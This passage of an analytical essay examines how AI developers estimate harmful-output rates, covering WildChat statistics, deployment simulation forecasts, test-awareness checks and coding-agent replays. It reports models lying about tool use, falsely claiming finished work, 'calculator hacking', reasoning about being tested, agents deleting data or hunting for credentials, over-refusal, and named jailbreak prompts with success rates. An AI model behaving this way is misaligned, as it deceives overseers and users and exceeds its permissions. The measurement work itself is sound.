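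A faithful translation of a hateful post is hateful text, so a judge that looks only for hateful language will flag it. But under OpenAI's policy, neither the request nor the answer is harmful. Correcting the judge would lower the failure rate, and removing the translations would also make the test a better measure of how the model handles requests for hateful content. The table still gives the uncorrected score, with a note. GPT-5.4 may have scored better partly because it refused more of these translations, which would be over-refusal.

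These translations also show that Challenging Prompts includes requests for permitted content, so a failure rate on the set is neither c nor b.

#### Intent across a conversation

Some conversations look harmful only when read as a whole. Someone might ask about a colleague's working hours, then about the building's entrances, and then about the penalties for assault. A classifier that scores each message separately could label all three benign, even though the full conversation would alarm a person reading it.

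The Astra card includes self-harm and violence tests in which the model has to recognise a danger that becomes clear only from the wider conversation, and respond in a way that reduces it. OpenAI also tests the model with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. AILuminate's single-message format can't include these cases.

The harmful share, h, depends on whether the evaluator counts messages or conversations. For example, one in 100 conversations might show a dangerous intent over ten messages, none of which breaks a rule by itself. In that case, h is zero if the evaluator labels each message alone and 1% if they label whole conversations. If the evaluator counts every message in a dangerous conversation as harmful, h also depends on how long such conversations are compared with others.

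#### Rules that depend on the user

Whether a request is harmful can also depend on who is asking, so the same words can be benign from an adult and harmful from a 15-year-old. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and applies stricter rules to them on sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts flagged as potentially high risk.

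Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is available for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through programmes that verify who they are. A request to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a security flaw, is therefore forbidden on Fable but may be ordinary work for an approved Mythos customer. If an evaluator follows each product's own rules, moving security firms from Fable to Mythos would lower the total share of requests counted as harmful, even if the firms kept making the same requests.

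### Benign requests in safety reports

Safety reports include benign requests mainly to measure over-refusal, which is when a model turns down people it should help. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely did this in its benign-request evaluations. In OpenAI's plot of safety against helpfulness, Astra improves on the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models without sacrificing either quality. OpenAI also considers whether the model adds unnecessary or judgmental warnings to its answers.

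If a model's conditional rate falls from 5% to 1% while its over-refusal rate rises from 1% to 20%, the model may have become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Together, the two rates show whether the developer has improved the model's judgement or just changed its threshold for refusing.

The benign-request harm rate, b, differs from the over-refusal rate, although both are measured on benign requests. Suppose a user asks for help with a diet and the model recommends a dangerous fast. An over-refusal test counts this as a success because the model didn't refuse. A low over-refusal rate therefore gives no information about b, even when a report lists it under a heading such as "benign requests". Evaluators could run a second judge on the same answers to look for harm, but they would find little in a test set of ordinary size. If b is 0.02%,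 as in the chatbot example, 5,000 benign prompts would produce one harmful answer on average, and more than a third of such test sets would produce none.

### How common are harmful requests?

The best public evidence on h is from 2023 and 2024. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website, with no account needed, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses over nearly 13 months. They ran OpenAI's moderation tool and Detoxify, an open classifier for toxic language, on the users' messages. They also ran the moderation tool on five other collections.

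| Source of the user messages | What counts as flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Flagged by either tool | 10.46% |
| WildChat | Flagged by Detoxify | 8.12% |
| WildChat | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | 6.05% |
| WildChat | Flagged by both tools | 3.73% |
| WildChat | Flagged by OpenAI's tool, but not as sexual | about 0.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | 3.08% |
| Open Assistant | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | 0.53% |
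| ShareGPT | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | 0.16% |
| Alpaca | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | 0.00% |

#### The judge

The flagged share of WildChat messages is 3.73% if both tools must flag a message and 10.46% if either one is enough. Only about a third of the messages flagged by at least one tool were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most really were toxic, which suggests that each tool misses a good deal and that the higher figure is closer to the truth, at least for toxicity. After early experiments, they also set Detoxify to flag anything scoring above 0.1. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer messages.

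Both tools detect toxic or unsafe text, but h depends on which requests a particular policy forbids. Someone who pastes in an abusive message and asks how to reply may be flagged, while a polite request for a phishing email may be missed because it contains no toxic language. The errors go in both directions, so it is unclear whether the figures overestimate or underestimate h.

#### The definition

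Sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the WildChat messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. If a policy allows adults to ask for sexual fiction, much of the 6.05% may be benign. Removing everything flagged as sexual leaves about 0.7%. This removes too much, because almost any developer would prohibit some sexual requests, such as any involving children. The harmful share could therefore vary by a factor of up to nine depending on the policy on sexual content alone.

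A difference this large matters when someone combines h with conditional rates from another source. Models A and B from the earlier example had the same unconditional rate when about 1% of requests were harmful. Suppose an analyst measured their conditional rates on a test with no sexual requests but used WildChat's 6.05% for h. The formula would give about 215 harmful outputs per 100,000 for A and 624 for B, so A would rank first. With 0.7%, the share that matches the test, the figures are about 113 for A and 90 for B, so B ranks first. The analyst ranks the models wrongly because h and c use different definitions of a harmful request.

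#### The product

The same tool flags 6.05% of requests in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and almost none in Alpaca. Alpaca's low figure is unsurprising, since a language model wrote its prompts. Experts wrote Dolly's prompts, and volunteers wrote Open Assistant's for a shared project. ShareGPT contains conversations that people chose to make public, and they may have been reluctant to share embarrassing ones. Only WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M record ordinary chatbot use. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure comes from a sample of 1,000 examples, so it could easily be off by half a percentage point or more.

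WildChat may not resemble a commercial chatbot either. A free service with no accounts probably attracts people who don't want their name attached to a request. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, a classifier labeled 61.9% as creative writing or help with writing and 6.7% as coding. A coding assistant for businesses would presumably receive far less sexual fiction and far more dual-use security questions.

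A small group of users can also produce a large part of the harmful traffic. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven well-known jailbreak prompts, most of them intended to produce sexual content. The most common appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of more than 18 times each. The seven prompts appeared 9,845 times in total, from at most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of all users. The share of users who send harmful requests may therefore be much smaller than the share of requests that are harmful, and banning a few hundred accounts could noticeably change h.

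The success of these jailbreaks also varied widely. "Do Anything Now" led to a flagged reply 15.83% of the time, and "JailMommy" 71.16%. Even among real attempts to defeat safeguards, the conditional rate depends heavily on which jailbreaks are popular.

#### Figures from developers

Developers could measure h on their own traffic, but none seems to have published a recent figure. The nearest substitute is the number of requests their safeguards block. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, it reported about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, and Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is right and users were asking for much the same things, more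 than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary, and an estimate of h based on blocks would have roughly halved with little change in the requests themselves.

False alarms matter so much because most requests are benign. The share that a classifier flags is:

flagged share = h × (share of harmful requests it catches) + (1 − h) × (share of benign requests it flags by mistake)

Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of benign requests. It flags 0.09% + 1.00% ≈ 1.09% of all requests, about eleven times the true harmful share. A developer that knows both error rates can solve the formula for h, but when h is this low, a small mistake in those rates can change the answer a lot. If the developer assumed a false-alarm rate of 1% and it was really 1.05%, it would overestimate h by more than half. When the flagged share is as high as WildChat's,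 an error of that size has little effect on the estimate.

OpenAI publishes output rates on representative traffic, which put only a loose limit on h. The GPT-5.5 card estimates that 0.056% of the model's turns would break the harassment policy before other safeguards act. Harmful answers to harmful requests can't outnumber all harmful answers, so h × c is at most u, and h is at most u / c. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the harassment conversations in Challenging Prompts. If the judges for the two tests agree, conversations that difficult can make up at most 0.056 / 17.8 ≈ 0.3% of traffic. But ordinary requests for harassment are probably easier to handle. If GPT-5.5 failed on only 1% of them, they could make up as much as 5.6% of traffic at the same output rate. h could also be zero, because all of the harassment might have come in reply to benign requests.

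## How is a rate over all traffic measured?

After release, a developer can measure an unconditional rate directly by having a judge label a random sample of the model's replies from production traffic, then dividing the number of harmful replies by the sample size. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. The judge labelled 110 replies per 100,000 as forbidden sexual content, which would be about 770 in a sample of 700,000 replies.

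The sample has to be random. Developers often study conversations that users reported or a filter flagged, because those contain more failures, but a rate calculated from them is conditional on the report or flag. OpenAI tests Astra for factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged such errors, and warns that the error rates will be much higher than in production.

The developer must also choose between counting what the model writes and counting what the user sees. Many services run separate classifiers that block some harmful replies before the user sees them. If a model writes 50 harmful replies per 100,000 and the classifiers block 40 of them, the unconditional rate is 50 per 100,000 for the model and 10 per 100,000 for the service. The estimates in the GPT-5.5 card cover the model alone, so OpenAI expects the rates in production to be lower.

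### Turns, conversations and users

A rate per turn doesn't tell a reader how many people receive harmful replies. Suppose that 50 turns per 100,000 are harmful and that each user receives 40 replies a week. If every reply carries the same independent risk, the chance that a user gets at least one harmful reply in a week is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^40 ≈ 2%

The same calculation works for any other unit:

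| Unit | Replies per unit | Share with at least one harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1 | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 5 | 0.25% |
| User per week | 40 | 2% |
| User per year | 2,080 | 65% |

Harmful replies probably cluster among certain users. A user who wants abusive messages will ask for several, and a model that has started to encourage someone's delusion may keep doing so for the rest of the conversation. Among a million users, the rate above produces 20,000 harmful replies a week. If each affected user receives five of them, they reach only 4,000 people, or 0.4% of users. The 2% is an upper limit on the share of users affected in a week, since the number of people affected can't exceed the number of harmful replies. Clustering matters even more over a year, because the same few people may account for most of the harm each week.

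The unit also affects how the evaluator draws the sample. Suppose half of all conversations have two turns and half have 18, and 0.01% of turns are harmful in the short conversations and 0.09% in the long ones. Long conversations contain 90% of the turns, so a random sample of turns gives a rate of 82 per 100,000. Picking conversations at random and checking one turn from each gives 50 per 100,000, because short conversations then count as much as long ones.

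Williams and colleagues sample turns when they use ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes sampling conversations uniformly and replacing the final reply in each, but reports results per 100,000 turns. If failures are more common late in long conversations, the two methods would give different rates for the same model.

### Deployment simulation

An audit of production traffic comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. Deployment simulation estimates the rate beforehand by replaying conversations from the previous model. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

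1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
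4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the judge's instructions for every kind.
5. Have the judge label the replies. The share showing each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model.
6. If the developer releases the model, apply the same judge to its production traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The forecast is therefore a rate standardised to the old model's traffic, and it is accurate only if users send the new model much the same requests.

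Replaying a single reply also misses some of the new model's effect on a conversation, because the prefix contains the old model's earlier answers. If the old model refused a request and the user gave up, the replay doesn't include the follow-up questions that a more compliant answer might have encouraged. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

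They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they made forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 they reconstructed afterwards what the simulation would have predicted. Besides the business, API and file-attachment traffic mentioned earlier, they left out OpenAI employees, the coding product Codex, and Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that users don't want saved. People who deliberately misuse the models may be more likely to use Temporary Chats or to opt out of sharing their data, so the measured rates may understate such misuse.

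The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, self-harm, and encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing web search results or claiming to have finished an unfinished task. A model can do these things whatever the user asks for. One of the nine, in which the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested, isn't harmful in itself.

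### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 when the actual rate is 15 therefore has an error of 1.5, as does a forecast of 15 when the actual rate is 10. The median error across the forecasts was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

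| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

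Across 60 forecasts, one for each kind of misbehaviour in each of three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who knew which kinds were common and which were rare would get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model, because rates vary much more between kinds of misbehaviour than between successive models. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 60 times as often as it encouraged delusions.

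GPT-5.2's rates, used unchanged as forecasts for GPT-5.4, do about as well as the simulation on both measures. The logarithmic correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, calculated from the rates Williams and colleagues publish for all 20 kinds. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple baseline, and the test didn't support them. For a forecast p, with K harmful turns in a sample of N, they scored each forecast by:

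loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The loss is higher when the forecast made the observed count less likely. The simulation had a lower loss than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss wasn't lower (p = 0.66). Common kinds dominate the average, because a given proportional error changes the loss more when the event is frequent. The simulation's biggest gain over the baseline, on lying about tools, almost exactly offset its biggest deficit, on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

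The simulation did better where the rate changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the baseline for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. This is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes. However, they don't know in advance which rates will change, and chance alone would produce at least eight wins out of 11 about one time in nine.

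#### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and concluded that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, and it was fairly common, so this one result is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer behaviours.

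For GPT-5.4, the audit of production traffic found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any they missed probably occur in fewer than about three turns per 100,000. This assumes that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds.

The audit can reveal a kind of misbehaviour even when the forecast of its rate is badly wrong. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common as with GPT-5.2.

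#### Replay errors and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce production conditions or because users send the new model different prompts. Williams and colleagues separated the two with the comparison described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 continued both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's. Suppose, hypothetically, that some misbehaviour occurs at these rates per 100,000 turns:

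- 20 when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast
- 25 when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations
- 50 when GPT-5.4 is in production

The change in prompts accounts for the step from 20 to 25, a factor of 1.25, and the change in environment accounts for the step from 25 to 50, a factor of 2. Multiplied together, they give the full error of 2.5. If the forecast had been 50, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have been exactly right by accident.

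In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software than in production, and say they have since fixed this. If they're right, better engineering could remove many of the worst errors.

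Later results partly support them. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations for the GPT-5.6 card, the median error was 1.2 for forbidden content, and OpenAI considers the errors mostly consistent with chance. For deception and other misaligned behaviour, the median was 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance.

Changed prompts may be harder to deal with. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, nearly six weeks before the traffic they were used to predict. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, but even these can't show what people will ask once a model gains a new tool or becomes much more capable. The four GPT-5 models were fairly similar products, so the modest errors from changed prompts are a poor guide to the errors a larger change would cause.

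#### Changes to the preregistration

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 test by filing their forecasts and method of analysis in a public archive before looking at the results. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the production results. OpenAI's summary describes the forecasts as preregistered but doesn't mention the revision.

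The researchers then found two mistakes after seeing the results. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it should have been 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. They had also made an error in converting Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts of production rates, a second baseline that they wanted the simulation to beat. The table gives the p-values for each version of the analysis, where a lower value is stronger evidence that the simulation is better:

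| Analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the previous model's rates. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts looked strong in April but shrank after the researchers fixed the baseline. Williams and colleagues say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, because they made the corrections after seeing the data. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, since both corrections made their own method look worse.

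### Can models tell that they are being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Replayed conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, because real users wrote the prompts.

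Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They showed its conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also had monitors search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how its behaviour will be graded or monitored.

| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
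|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed all the problems from SWE-Bench, a public set of coding tasks, as tests, but its reasoning while working on them never mentioned being tested for alignment.

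These results favour replay over artificial tests, but they don't show that a conditional rate is always less realistic, because the comparison didn't include Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its traditional evaluations use production traffic and therefore avoid the problem. An evaluator could measure c on harmful requests from real traffic without giving the model any more clues that it is being tested than a replay does. A conditional rate is most likely to be falsely low when the prompts are artificial.

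### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as reading files, running programs or sending network requests, and the files and services it used have often changed by the time the task is simulated. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

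OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They worked with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

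The researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds, and a better judge might detect more differences. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for later models, the simulated version won 42% of the time for Sol itself and 42.6% for Astra. These tests used different models and tasks, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the simulator got worse.

For the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with level 3 for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Minor flags, at levels 1 and 2, were also less common for Astra (13.6% of tasks) than for Sol (19.5%). But the judge flagged Astra more often for searching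 for passwords and other credentials.

The denominator includes only tasks in which the agent used at least one tool and OpenAI could reconstruct the files. A single task can involve a lot of work, so Astra's 63 serious flags per 100,000 tasks can't be compared with a rate per 100,000 ChatGPT turns. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers', and treats the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company.

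Astra appears to have noticed the simulation more often than GPT-5.2 did in chat. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. Astra's stated awareness therefore doesn't explain its lower rate, though it could have noticed the simulation without mentioning it.

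An earlier forecast for coding agents, based on replaying internal tasks, suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI later saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol.

### Replay without private data

Outside researchers can't see a developer's production traffic, but they can replay public conversations. In the WildChat replay described earlier, Williams and colleagues compared rates in the new replies from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the models' production rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the true rate were 20 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 would give an estimate of about 8 or 49. Forecasts from the WildChat replay correctly identified which of two models would show more of a given kind of misbehaviour in production 63.9%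 of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) is a longer analysis of the same idea that adds GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to its rate in production, even though no such behaviour existed when people wrote the prompts, so old conversations can reveal a new model's faults. But 5% of the estimates in the longer analysis were wrong by a factor of more than 11.

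WildChat works worst for misbehaviour that depends on tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. They identified six kinds of misbehaviour as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme cases may account for much of that difference, because the average error across all eight kinds of misalignment they tracked, including these six, was only 3.6. Either way, an outsider shouldn't rely on WildChat to estimate how a coding agent will behave.

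Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which helps a judge tell a lie from an honest mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. It roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without evidence that the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers. Their ranking of the models agreed closely with one from Petri, an auditing tool that writes its own test scenarios. But they had no production data from the other developers, so nobody has checked whether WildChat predicts those companies' actual rates. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models best, because its conversations came from earlier versions of ChatGPT.

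### What do developers publish?

OpenAI piloted estimates of this kind in its GPT-5.4 system card by having GPT-5.4 replay GPT-5.2's conversations. For the GPT-5.5 card, the new model replayed GPT-5.4's conversations. In that card, OpenAI called the pipeline experimental and warned that some estimates had significant biases, which it could see because GPT-5.4's rates in the replay differed from its rates in production.

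By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI considered the method well enough tested to report predicted changes between models. OpenAI compares a replay by GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of the same traffic by GPT-5.5, not with GPT-5.5's production rates. If replaying traffic halves both models' measured rates, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. It also predicted falls of about 10% in concealed uncertainty and 30% in false claims of completed work.

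OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one as large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many kinds of misbehaviour at once. With 20 kinds, as in the research, about two changes would count as significant by chance even if the models were identical. OpenAI reports only the four changes above as significant, so one or two of them could easily be noise.

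The absolute rates are even less reliable. The GPT-5.6 card reports harassment at 8.6 per 100,000 turns for Sol, less than a sixth of the 56 per 100,000 that the GPT-5.5 card reported for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when both models replayed the same conversations, so most of the drop must come from changes in the replay, the judge or the traffic. OpenAI says it changed the pipeline so much between the two cards that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against GPT-5.5's production rates. For GPT-5.5, it therefore had to skip checking forecasts after release, the final step of the method and the one that distinguishes it from an ordinary benchmark.

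It is unclear whether any other AI developer publishes comparable forecasts. The Anthropic tests described earlier use chosen sets of harmful and benign requests, so their scores aren't estimates for all traffic. Meta's and YouTube's prevalence figures describe past views and don't forecast the effect of a new model. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. A company could publish the size of the errors without releasing any private conversations.

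## Do the two rates rank real models differently?

OpenAI has published both kinds of rate for four successive models, and the two rank the models differently. Williams and colleagues list each model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts beside its rate in production traffic, for nine kinds of forbidden content. Averaging the nine test scores and adding up the nine production rates gives:

| Model | Average failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Total of the production rates, per 100,000 turns |
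|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 195 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 233 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% | 274 |

GPT-5.4 has the second-lowest rate on the test but the highest in production, while GPT-5 has the third-lowest on the test and the lowest in production. In the hate category alone, GPT-5.4 failed about half as often as GPT-5 on the test (5.7% against 11.7%) but more than three times as often in production (39.0 against 11.4 per 100,000).

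The totals are rough, partly because a reply that counts as both hate and harassment is counted twice. Sexual content makes up 40% of GPT-5.4's total, and without it GPT-5.4 moves ahead of GPT-5.1 in production, though GPT-5 still has the lowest rate. The production rates also come from each model's own traffic, so some of the differences may be due to what users asked.

A wrong ranking could have consequences, because OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts in its system cards and its launch decisions.

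### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues checked whether the Challenging Prompts score and the production rate for each harm changed in the same direction in each of three releases: GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The directions matched in 16 of 27 cases, and in 7 of the 13 where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying past conversations gave the right direction in 20 of the 27 cases and 12 of the 13.

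Most of that gap comes from extremism. None of the four models failed on any extremism conversation in the test, which produced three ties, and the researchers count ties as wrong answers. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts is right in 16 of 24 cases and replay in 17. Among the large changes, the scores are 7 and 9 out of 10. Replay deserves only limited credit for extremism because the counts are tiny. GPT-5.1's production rate of 2.0 per 100,000 amounts to about four replies, and GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 to about two, in samples of roughly 200,000 conversations each.

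Someone tossing a coin would get at least 16 of 24 right about one time in 13. The test did worst on the first two releases, where it got nine of 16 right. On the test, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on all eight harms other than extremism, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on the same eight. In production, four of the eight rates rose and four fell with GPT-5.1, while three rose and five fell with GPT-5.2.

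For GPT-5.4 it got seven of eight right, but most of the score changes were small enough to be noise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as generally on par with GPT-5.2 and identifies only two statistically significant improvements, on non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm.

That good result also depends on which system card the scores come from. In the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.4 fails more often than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors, which matches the rise in both production rates. But in the GPT-5.5 card, where OpenAI rescored the older models, GPT-5.4 fails less often than GPT-5.2 on both. If the later scores are used wherever they exist, Challenging Prompts would give the right prediction in 14 of 27 cases, and in only 5 of the 13 with large changes.

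### Two disagreements

Replay helps to explain why a test score and a production rate move in opposite directions, because it gives two models the same conversations. The table shows two of the clearest disagreements:

| | Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 1.8% to 4.1% | 6.6% to 3.9% |
| Production, per 100,000 turns | 35.2 to 19.7 | 53.0 to 88.7 |
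| Replay, per 100,000 turns | 26.1 to 14.3 | 56.2 to 37.8 |

Both replay figures in each pair appear to come from the older model's conversations. Williams and colleagues don't say so outright, but GPT-5.4's replay rates in the corresponding rows are identical to the forecasts they made from GPT-5.2's conversations.

#### Violent wrongdoing

Given the same conversations, GPT-5.1 produced 45% less violent wrongdoing than GPT-5, so a change in what users asked can't explain the fall. Such changes seem to have mattered very little, since GPT-5.1's replay rate was almost the same on GPT-5's conversations (14.3) as on what appear to be its own (14.8). GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on a set of hard conversations but better on a representative sample, so the ranking depends on which requests are in the denominator.

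Benign requests probably aren't the reason. Williams and colleagues define violent wrongdoing as complying with requests about violent harm or related crimes, so nearly all of these outputs should be answers to harmful requests. With b close to zero and the same traffic for both models, the conditional and unconditional rates on that traffic must rank them the same way. So GPT-5.1 was probably safer than GPT-5 on the harmful requests people actually sent.

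Challenging Prompts gives the opposite order because OpenAI selected conversations that earlier models had failed on. GPT-5.1 may have become better at refusing ordinary requests for help with violence and worse at handling the difficult ones. The order of Models X and Y in the earlier example changed with the mix of harmful requests in the same way. A test made from a random sample of harmful requests might have given the same order as production.

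In samples of about 200,000 conversations, the production rates amount to about 70 cases for GPT-5 and 39 for GPT-5.1, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Rates also drift while a single model is in service, but for the kinds of misbehaviour that vary most, they change more between models. Drift is therefore a less convincing explanation for a rate that nearly halved.

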